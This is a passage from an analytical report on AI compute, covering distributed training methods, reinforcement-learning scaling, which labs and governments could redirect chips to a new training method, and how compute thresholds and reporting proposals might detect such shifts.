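The smaller run needs links that a few channels of a modern optical fiber can provide. On an ordinary business connection of 0.01 terabits (10 billion bits) per second, the sites would spend about five years just exchanging gradients.

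The larger run needs links 30 times as fast as a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the 4,800 km network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Getting permits would be a bigger obstacle than the cost, since the fiber would cross many states. A company that had just discovered a better training method couldn't wait for the permits, so it would have to use the links it already had.

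### Why more chips eventually stop helping

The critical batch size also limits how much a company can shorten a run by adding chips. To finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 10 days instead of 100, it would need ten times as many chips and would have 3.4 seconds for each update. The links would have to be ten times as fast, which is still feasible. To finish in one day, it would have 0.34 seconds for each update. Light takes about 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber, so on a network of that length communication would add at least 7% to the time for each update, even with unlimited bandwidth. Long before the run got that short, each chip would have so little text to process per update that much of its time would be wasted.

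Reinforcement learning has a different minimum time, because the model needs time to finish its attempts. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 7,400 updates. If each attempt is 14,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, an attempt takes 140 seconds, and 7,400 rounds run one after another take 12 days on any number of chips. Khatri and colleagues overlapped the rounds by letting the trainer get up to eight updates ahead of the rollouts, which could in principle reduce the 12 days to a day and a half.

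The minimum training time matters more for long tasks. If each attempt at a programming project takes two hours, 1,000 updates take 83 days when each update's attempts start only after the previous update, and at least 10 days when attempts for successive updates overlap. A larger fleet could run more attempts in parallel or train several models at once, but it couldn't shorten each two-hour attempt.

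### Training with less communication

Companies without fast links between sites can have the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of updates, such as 30 or 500. The sites then average their changes, use the average to update a shared model, and continue training from that model.

This isn't equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured the cost with an exchange every 30 updates. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary data parallelism:

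| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's loss penalty grows with the number of model copies but shrinks as the model gets larger. In tests on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training while cutting communication more than 100-fold. It also worked with larger batches, so it could use more chips efficiently.

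Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same experiments that a company using eight copies instead of one would need 1.5 times as many FLOP for the same result. Extrapolated to 10,000 copies, the factor is about 6. A large AI company would have perhaps ten or twenty sites, so its penalty should be near the lower figure, which would reduce an overhang by about 0.2 orders of magnitude.

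Another weakness of the original method is that all sites have to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google that removes this wait. Each site, when ready, sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without its failed chips.

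One of their experiments is close to what a company would do with redeployable compute. They trained a small model on four groups of chips and added up to twelve more groups for half of the work. With all twelve, training took 62% of the original time. This is the best possible result, because half the work still ran at the original speed and the other half ran four times as fast (0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625). Ordinary training took 80% of the original time with the same extra chips, and was no faster with a smaller addition. The team also mixed two generations of Google's TPUs in one run without making the model worse, so a company could use its older chips alongside new ones.

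A model can be trained across several sites even if the connections between them are quite slow. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. The new method scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

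All of these models are small. Pretraining a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less than 10^26. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for models with more than 100 billion parameters. The trend in the table is encouraging for large models, but a company would take a considerable risk by combining an untested way of splitting the work with an untested training method.

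### The largest runs across sites so far

AI companies already train individual frontier models across more than one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists Gemini and an OpenAI model among those trained across several data centers. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings using data parallelism, and Nvidia tested the same approach on a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Sites are often much closer together than that. SemiAnalysis' *Multi datacenter training* describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that are about 15 miles (24 km) from each other.

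SpaceX had trouble training on three campuses at once, partly because of delays on links of little more than 10 miles. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites over a longer distance, and in its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites" supporting a single training job. Even with the chips and fiber in place, training across sites requires software that can cope with the delays.

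Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the public internet, but Epoch AI estimates that their largest pretraining runs used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run, used more than 800 separate machines.

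A successor to pretraining could be easier or harder to spread across data centers than today's methods. Epoch AI warns that a future method might need much more communication between chips, in which case a company with one giant campus could scale it up further than one with the same number of chips at twenty sites.

### The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

The rise of reasoning models is the closest precedent for a fleet moving to a new method. OpenAI had reportedly worked on them since 2023, so at least nine months passed before the first release. After that, compute grew very quickly.

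| Release | Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Epoch AI's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | No figure | 135 |
| December 2024 | o1 | No figure | 142 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 139 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 10 times o1's | 147 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 10 times Grok 3's | 147 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Perhaps 10 times o3's | 150 |

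The o3 figure comes from OpenAI and the Grok 4 figure from xAI, as reported in Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Ord inferred the GPT-5 figure from how many tokens the model needs to match o3.

Such growth was possible because the starting point was so low. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a new training technique, not to much more training compute. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was enough for "huge gains". Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage for R1, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model. Khatri and colleagues give a much lower share, 3.75%, for the related model R1-Zero. On either figure, DeepSeek could have increased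 its spending on reinforcement learning severalfold before it matched the cost of pretraining.

Companies that followed needed even less compute. Microsoft used under 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning on Phi-4-reasoning, because it had first trained the model on worked solutions from o3-mini. A company that can train on the outputs of a rival's model may skip much of the scale-up in reinforcement learning.

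Epoch AI warned that this growth couldn't last. If labs kept increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every few months, it would match the compute used in the largest training runs within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, which was then growing about fourfold a year. xAI seems to have reached this point first. Its *Grok 4* (2025) says the company ran reinforcement learning on its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster "at pretraining scale". That phrase may refer to chip time rather than FLOP, and reinforcement learning gets fewer FLOP out of each chip-hour than pretraining does.

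How much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds to a lab's total training compute depends on how much the lab already uses relative to pretraining. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute. Going from 1 unit of reinforcement learning to 10 raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Going from 100 units to 1,000 raises it from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by almost ten.

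Ord argues that reinforcement learning also yields poor returns on compute. In OpenAI's published charts, raising a score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute when the compute was used for answering, but about 10,000 times more when it was used for reinforcement learning. Ord concluded in November 2025 that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over, with perhaps one or two more tenfold increases left.

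The estimate rests mostly on one contest and one company, and it assumes that the training recipe stays about the same. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in how high they can go, as well as in how quickly they get there. Their results follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. More compute moves a model along its curve toward A, but only a better recipe raises A. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* adds that most runs are too small to come near the ceiling. Over the range they cover, each doubling of compute brings roughly the same gain. A lab that has scaled up quickly may therefore see no sign of the ceiling until its runs are close to it.

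### What else could explain the speed-up

Capabilities improved faster in this period. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index beginning in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning may not explain both, because the first began five months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

The exact month is uncertain because many of the scores have error ranges of several points. But models that answer without long reasoning were also getting better. GPT-4o scored 128 in May 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 140 in July 2025, before its developers released a reasoning version. Better data and pretraining recipes probably account for part of this improvement. Reasoning models may also have contributed indirectly, because developers can train other models on their output.

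Much of the remaining gain came from letting models think longer. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor and found that the newer model was only slightly better when it wrote the same number of tokens, and that most of its advantage appeared when it wrote about 30 times as many. Reinforcement learning made the extra tokens useful, but a fleet has to generate them for every question, so this part of the speed-up depended more on chips for inference than on chips for training.

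The index may also overstate how broad the improvement was. Labs concentrated on mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers, and benchmarks test these subjects heavily for the same reason. Finally, xAI reported making its training six times as efficient while scaling up, so some of Grok 4's improvement came from its engineers' work rather than from using ten times more compute.

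### Fast growth until the fleet is full

Suppose a new method starts with 1% of a company's fleet and its compute grows tenfold every four months, as reinforcement learning's did between o1 and o3. If the fleet stays the same size, the method fills it in eight months. If the fleet triples every year, this takes nine and a half:

| Months | Compute used by the method | Size of the fleet | Share of the fleet |
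|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 9.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 24 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 100% |

While a new training method is spreading through the fleet, the compute devoted to it grows at a rate of 1,000-fold a year. Once the whole fleet is using the method, that compute grows threefold a year. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, progress from added compute falls to about a sixth of its earlier rate within a few weeks.

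Starting with a smaller share of the fleet lengthens the period of fast growth, but not by much. If the fleet's size is constant, a method that starts at 0.1% of it grows fast for 12 months, and one that starts at 0.01% does so for 16. A company that limits the method to a quarter of its chips, because it has customers to serve, reaches that limit in under six months from a 1% start. A fleet ten times as large adds only four months of fast growth, though the method ends up with ten times as much compute.

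Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning must have slowed after 2025. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 training FLOP went to reinforcement learning, tenfold growth every four months would have required about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP by November 2026. At 30% utilization, all the AI chips likely to be running worldwide by the end of 2026 could perform only about 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

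## Which firms and states could move the most compute after a breakthrough?

A company can use chips for a new training method only if it is free to take them off their current work. At the end of 2025, Google was probably in the strongest position, because it owned more AI chips than any other company and used about half of them for its own work. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very few chips but could redirect most of the ones they rented. Outside the United States, only China's government seemed able to assemble a comparable fleet, and it would have had to pool chips from many companies.

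### Who decides what a chip does

| Arrangement | Example | Who can change the chip's work |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses its own chips | Meta's recommendation systems | The owner |
| A lab rents chips for years | Anthropic at New Carlisle | The lab |
| An owner leases chips but can end the lease early | SpaceXAI's lease to Anthropic | The lab, until the notice period ends |
| A cloud company sells access to a lab's model | Claude on Amazon's cloud | Usually the cloud company |
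| Anyone hosts a model that is free to download | Chinese models in data centers with US chips | The host |

An example of the fourth arrangement is a business using Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon receives the requests and assigns the machines that answer them. Anthropic earns money from those machines, but as Epoch AI points out, a developer may have no operational control over such machines, in which case it can't switch them to research.

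Who pays for the chips is also a poor guide to who controls them. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on other companies' clouds, counts all the sales as revenue, and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI paid nothing for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, and counted only 20% of those sales as revenue. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales.

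Epoch AI's figures imply that such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have equaled up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, but Epoch AI's total for OpenAI probably leaves them out.

A developer has even less control over a model that anyone can download. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is helping these models spread. But the Chinese developers couldn't use the U.S. chips that run their models to train a successor.

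### Five labs at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest AI developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
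| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order. The range for DeepMind is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

OpenAI disclosed that its total electrical capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The main source for Anthropic's total is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. As a rival, OpenAI has reasons to misstate that figure, and Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have been low relative to its capacity because it added most of that capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. The New Carlisle site alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible for Anthropic.

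OpenAI and Anthropic were closer in research compute than in total compute. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers, while Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research. At those shares, OpenAI's December fleet would have included about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research, and Anthropic's about 710,000. Either company could have moved that many chips to a new method without taking any from customers, but it would have had to stop all its other research.

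OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets have both grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was more than 20 times its bill for all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expected their computing power to roughly quadruple over the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic nearly 5 million, together 29% of the roughly 41 million likely to be running worldwide. At the end of 2025, they had a combined 15% to 20%.

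SpaceXAI has greatly expanded Colossus 2 but rents out much of its compute, including all of Colossus 1, so it owns far more than it could use at short notice.

### The chips outside the five labs

The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the compute in use at the end of 2025 if the world total was 16 million, or about half if it was 12 million. Epoch AI thinks the five labs probably had less than half. The rest served smaller AI developers, freely downloadable models, and systems for recommending content, generating images or doing biology.

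Google owned about a quarter of the AI compute sold by then, or 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 4 million were running. Google says about half of its capacity goes to Google Cloud, which includes business customers of its Gemini models. That leaves about 2 million for DeepMind's other work, advertising, recommendations and the rest of the company. In principle, Google could have moved all 2 million, more than OpenAI's entire fleet, to a new method without breaking a cloud contract.

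The financial cost would have been very high, since advertising pays for most of what Google does. It would be more realistic for Google to take some chips from each product and accept slightly worse recommendations for a few months.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, counting chips it had bought but not yet installed. In mid-2025 it split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems, according to outside estimates. It then shifted sharply toward frontier AI and also began renting compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. As at Google, a single executive could decide to take chips from the company's own products.

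Amazon and Microsoft own very large fleets too, but have promised much of their capacity to others. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 920,000 H100s, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have been using more than half of them. Amazon couldn't simply take those chips back if its own researchers found a better training method.

A lab that wanted more than its own fleet would have these options:

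| Source of chips | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's other research | Days to weeks | Lost research |
| Its own products, or its parent company's | Weeks | Lost revenue and angry customers |
| Chips it has leased to others | 90 days at SpaceXAI, often years elsewhere | The tenant's contract |
| Chips that others rent | Weeks to more than a year | Few are free, and bidding raises the price |
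| New chips | At least 6 months | Limited production |

Apart from SpaceXAI's notice period, the times are rough judgments based on the contracts and lead times described earlier.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were commercially available to rent. This counts all compute that owners offer to customers, and most of it already had a customer in 2026.

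Suppose a lab wanted a million H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 2.4 billion H100-hours. In late November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, and a B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, rented for up to $8.92. At those prices the lab would pay $7 billion to $9 billion, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter. But it would need about a ninth of the rental market, and a bid of that size would push prices up.

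Contracts would slow the lab down more than price would. If a cloud company's customers have one-year contracts that began at evenly spaced times, 27% of the contracts will expire within 100 days. With three-year contracts, which CoreWeave now requires, only 9% will. To get the remaining chips sooner, the lab would have to pay customers to give them up. Startups with idle servers would probably agree quickly, but a hospital group running its software on rented chips would want much more money.

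If a breakthrough leaked, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for the same spare chips, and most of the money would go to the chips' current holders. New production couldn't relieve the shortage quickly. In May, the think tank CNAS (2026) described chip production as "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI compute.

The reserve of chips that leading labs could rent may shrink. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Few chips would then be left to rent, but the labs would have little need for them because they would already have most of the world's compute.

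### The United States and China

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But a national total is a poor guide to how far a state could scale up one method, because rival companies hold the chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) makes this argument about China. It estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, compared with 5% to 10% for OpenAI, but describes a hypothetical national project that pools two-thirds of China's chips, or 10% of the world total. That would be 1.6 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, about as many as DeepMind used.

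China would have trouble turning such a pool into one large training run, because even its biggest sites are small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7% of Colossus 2's total, or closer to 5% if Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. Cottier and Bye found only two sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus. A pool of 1.6 million H100-equivalents would therefore take about 20 sites of this size.

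The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, looked for water vapor and moving fans to see which buildings were running, and inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has. The site also gets only about a third as much computation per watt as Colossus 2.

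At 30% utilization, a site this size, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. If a breakthrough depended on a good idea rather than a record-size training run, Huawei could reproduce it on one campus. China would be much further behind in running experiments and in serving the finished model.

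Chip supply is the main reason China's sites are small. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, with a combined peak speed less than half that of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is especially scarce. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

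Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that these companies would have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity.

But a tenant in another country can lose access to rented compute. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals, which were legal at the time. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure on Chinese developers from both Washington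 and their American competitors. Parekh thinks the US lead, now three to six months, could grow to nine.

The forecast of 2.8 million came out before the rule, so it is probably too high now, by an amount that depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path more likely than either strict enforcement or a deal with Beijing.

### The Gulf states and Europe

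Carnegie reports that the Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract AI developers. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates is one result. A government that hosts a data center can shut it down, but would find it much harder to use the chips for its own training run, because the tenant has the software and the staff. The United States could also stop supplying chips to a host that seized them.

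Europe has less compute to redirect. JUPITER, a publicly funded German supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Over 100 days at 30% utilization, it could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to test a new method seriously, but Colossus 2 could perform more than 60 times as much. European governments and companies could also rent American-owned chips located in Europe, on the same terms as other customers.

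### What a government could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, probably gives the US government its broadest power over private compute. It allows the president to put orders for national defense ahead of a company's other business, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. It also protects a company from damages if following an order forces it to break another contract. A cloud company could therefore reassign chips rented by a customer to a government project without being liable to that customer.

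No president is publicly known to have used the Defense Production Act to take over chips for an AI training run, and a company could challenge such an order in court. President Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The US government can use export controls to deny chips to a foreign user, but not to choose how those chips are used instead.

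China's 2010 law on national defense mobilization allows the state to requisition civilian resources after it declares a mobilization. Informal instructions may matter more. US regulators approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but Chinese authorities blocked the purchases, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that officials told AI labs to use Chinese chips for inference and were considering whether to allow Nvidia's H200s for advanced research.

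Serving customers on Huawei's chips would help after a breakthrough, because it would free Nvidia's chips for training. Beijing can evidently influence which chips Chinese companies use. Making rival companies pool their chips, engineers and trade secrets in one project would be a much bigger step. In either China or the United States, that could take longer than a leading lab would need to scale up the new method on its own.

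### Would outsiders notice?

Outsiders would see almost no change if a lab switched its research chips to a new method, because the chips would stay in the same buildings and use a similar amount of power. If the lab also reassigned chips that serve customers, those customers would notice tighter limits or slower replies, but an ordinary surge in demand has the same effects. A large bid for rented chips would raise rents, although rents rose for most of 2026 without any such event.

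People with access to a lab can see more, but can't always publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers, which would also be true of a new training method.

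Governments have mostly used the size of individual training runs to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses 10^26, as did a since-withdrawn US export framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

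This kind of threshold applies to each model separately, so it doesn't measure how much of a fleet a method is using. Anthropic's research chips of December 2025 could perform about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The company could use all of that to test a new method in 1,800 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, all far below the 10^26 threshold. The threshold also doesn't adjust for efficiency. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, a model that would have exceeded the threshold could fall well below it.

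backslashN sees the December disclosures as very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since much smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov's caution about the largest Claude models applies here too.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic drew a similar lesson for regulation, warning that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some very capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This makes the proposal more credible, though outsiders can't check its efficiency claim.

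A lower threshold would cover more models but would still not show how a lab allocates its chips. Limits based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan criticizes for missing reinforcement learning, have a related weakness, because a lab could move most of its chips to a method that works after pretraining without changing its pretraining loss.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company regularly publish what share of its compute goes to customers, to research that makes models more capable, and to other research. Each company would also report its idle share, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, customers take 19%, and 7% is idle. In a fleet the size of Anthropic's in December 2025, an idle share of 7%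 would be about 83,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the Horinger site.

Dean and Larsen raise the possibility of reports every two weeks, which would be frequent enough to catch a lab moving a large part of its compute from serving customers to research. Outsiders now have to infer such moves, as Tadepalli did when estimating how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra research compute. Anthropic has taken a step toward such reporting by publishing its July snapshot, and it plans to give evaluators from several organizations lasting access to its internal data.

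The proposal depends on honest records and on judgments about which research makes models more capable, and Dean and Larsen concede that many cases are unclear. They don't think the basic version is reliable enough to use on a company with a strong motive to mislead, but they think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

The easiest shift for a lab would be to move all its pretraining chips to a successor method, but even accurate figures wouldn't show it. Both uses would count as capabilities research, so the published shares wouldn't change.

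## Would installed compute make progress jump after a stall?

Outsiders might not notice a lab moving its chips to a successor method. They would notice the result if progress then jumped, with improvements that normally take years arriving within months. A jump of this kind requires four things:

1. A large fleet exists, and its owner can move it to the new method.
2. The new method improves with more compute.
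3. Labs can make it work at large scale without years of intermediate steps.
4. Somebody who controls a fleet wants to move fast.

### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that companies could redirect their installed chips to a new method. In 100 days, the chips Anthropic had in December 2025 could have supplied 31 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, and the company already used about 60% of its compute for research. The main risk is that the new method might run poorly on the installed chips.

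It is harder to judge whether an unknown method would improve with more compute, but past changes offer some evidence. Of those Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the switch from LSTMs to transformers had an advantage that clearly grew with the size of the run. They estimate that advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 compute levels. Later improvements to transformers and the choice of optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) each helped by roughly the same factor at every scale they tried.

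An ordinary method would still gain from a large fleet, because the model it improves gets better with compute anyway. A method like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, would gain more. Suppose its efficiency relative to the old method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If a company scaled it up 31-fold, that relative efficiency would rise 2.8-fold, so the gain would match an 87-fold increase in compute with the old method.

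The argument is weaker on the need for intermediate steps. Stein-Perlman argues in an AI Impacts article on overhangs that a 10^28 FLOP training run would go better if the lab had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, but doesn't know how much better. GPT-4.5 ran into this problem because much of its hardware was new and failed in unfamiliar ways. Still, 3 to 19 months looks like enough time to release a model trained with a new method, if the method runs well on existing chips. Only unusually bad delays would last for years.

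A lab with a much better method would be under great pressure to use it before a competitor did, because the leading labs are close together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But he wrote this while explaining why Anthropic had delayed a pretraining run, so a lab can choose to hold back. The discoverer might also be a startup with no compute fleet, but Newman thinks one of the current leaders would be at least as likely to absorb the idea as the startup would be to overtake them.

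### Catching up or resuming the old pace

How far progress would jump depends on what a lab loses during a stall. Stein-Perlman considers two simplified models of a lab that pauses larger training runs and later resumes them. In one, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and the lab returns to it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at its old pace from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves the lab permanently two years behind.

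Suppose a lab's largest run used 10^26 FLOP and its runs had been growing fivefold a year. To catch up with that trend after a two-year stall, the lab would need a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP almost at once. If it only resumed its old growth rate, it would do another run of about 10^26 FLOP, then one of 5 × 10^26 a year later, and would stay a factor of 25 below the old trend for as long as the trend lasted.

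Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between the two, and suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. Patel and Han's small experiments allow a rough answer for 2019. They found that better data and better models together cut the compute needed for a given score about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025. A company that suddenly received a 2025-sized cluster in 2019 would therefore have wasted most of it. If this holds for large models, a lab can't return to the old trend with compute alone, because it also needs the methods it would have developed along the way.

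Companies would discover some of those methods during the stall. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine OpenAI's proposal for a common limit on pretraining loss. They warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. A company could then grow very quickly, and perhaps return close to the original trend, if the limit ended or the company broke it. Competitors could also steal the unused methods.

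Less of this unused knowledge should build up during a pretraining stall than under a legal limit, because labs could still use a better recipe in a run of the same size. Anthropic seems to have done that in 2026. The unused knowledge would mostly concern methods that help only in larger runs.

There are also feedback loops. Stein-Perlman lists several ways in which AI progress causes more of it: better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, help with the research itself and generate useful data. A pause interrupts these loops, which makes a full return to the old trend less likely. (Progress can also frighten people into restricting AI, but Stein-Perlman thinks the loops speed things up on balance.)

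Most of these loops keep running in a relative stall, since reinforcement learning continues to improve the models. This makes catching up in pretraining more plausible than it would be after a general stall, but it also leaves less to catch up on. Capabilities improved faster than before while OpenAI's pretraining seemed stuck, so a successor would have added to progress that had not stalled.

### Taking chips from other work

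Nearly all installed AI chips were in use in 2026. One reasonable objection is therefore that there is no overhang, because anyone who wanted chips for a new purpose would have to outbid their current users.

However, a leading lab can gain only limited research compute by diverting the chips that serve its customers. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so shutting Claude down entirely would increase the compute available for research by less than half. At its third-quarter revenue, 100 days without customers would cost the company about $18 billion. It would do much better to keep its customers and pause other research.

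In 100 days, the research chips in the December 2025 fleet could supply 18 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, compared with 31 times for the whole fleet. High demand therefore shrinks the overhang by about 0.2 orders of magnitude but doesn't remove it. The main loss is the experiments the lab gives up, which is serious if the new method disappoints.

### Would labs find the method early?

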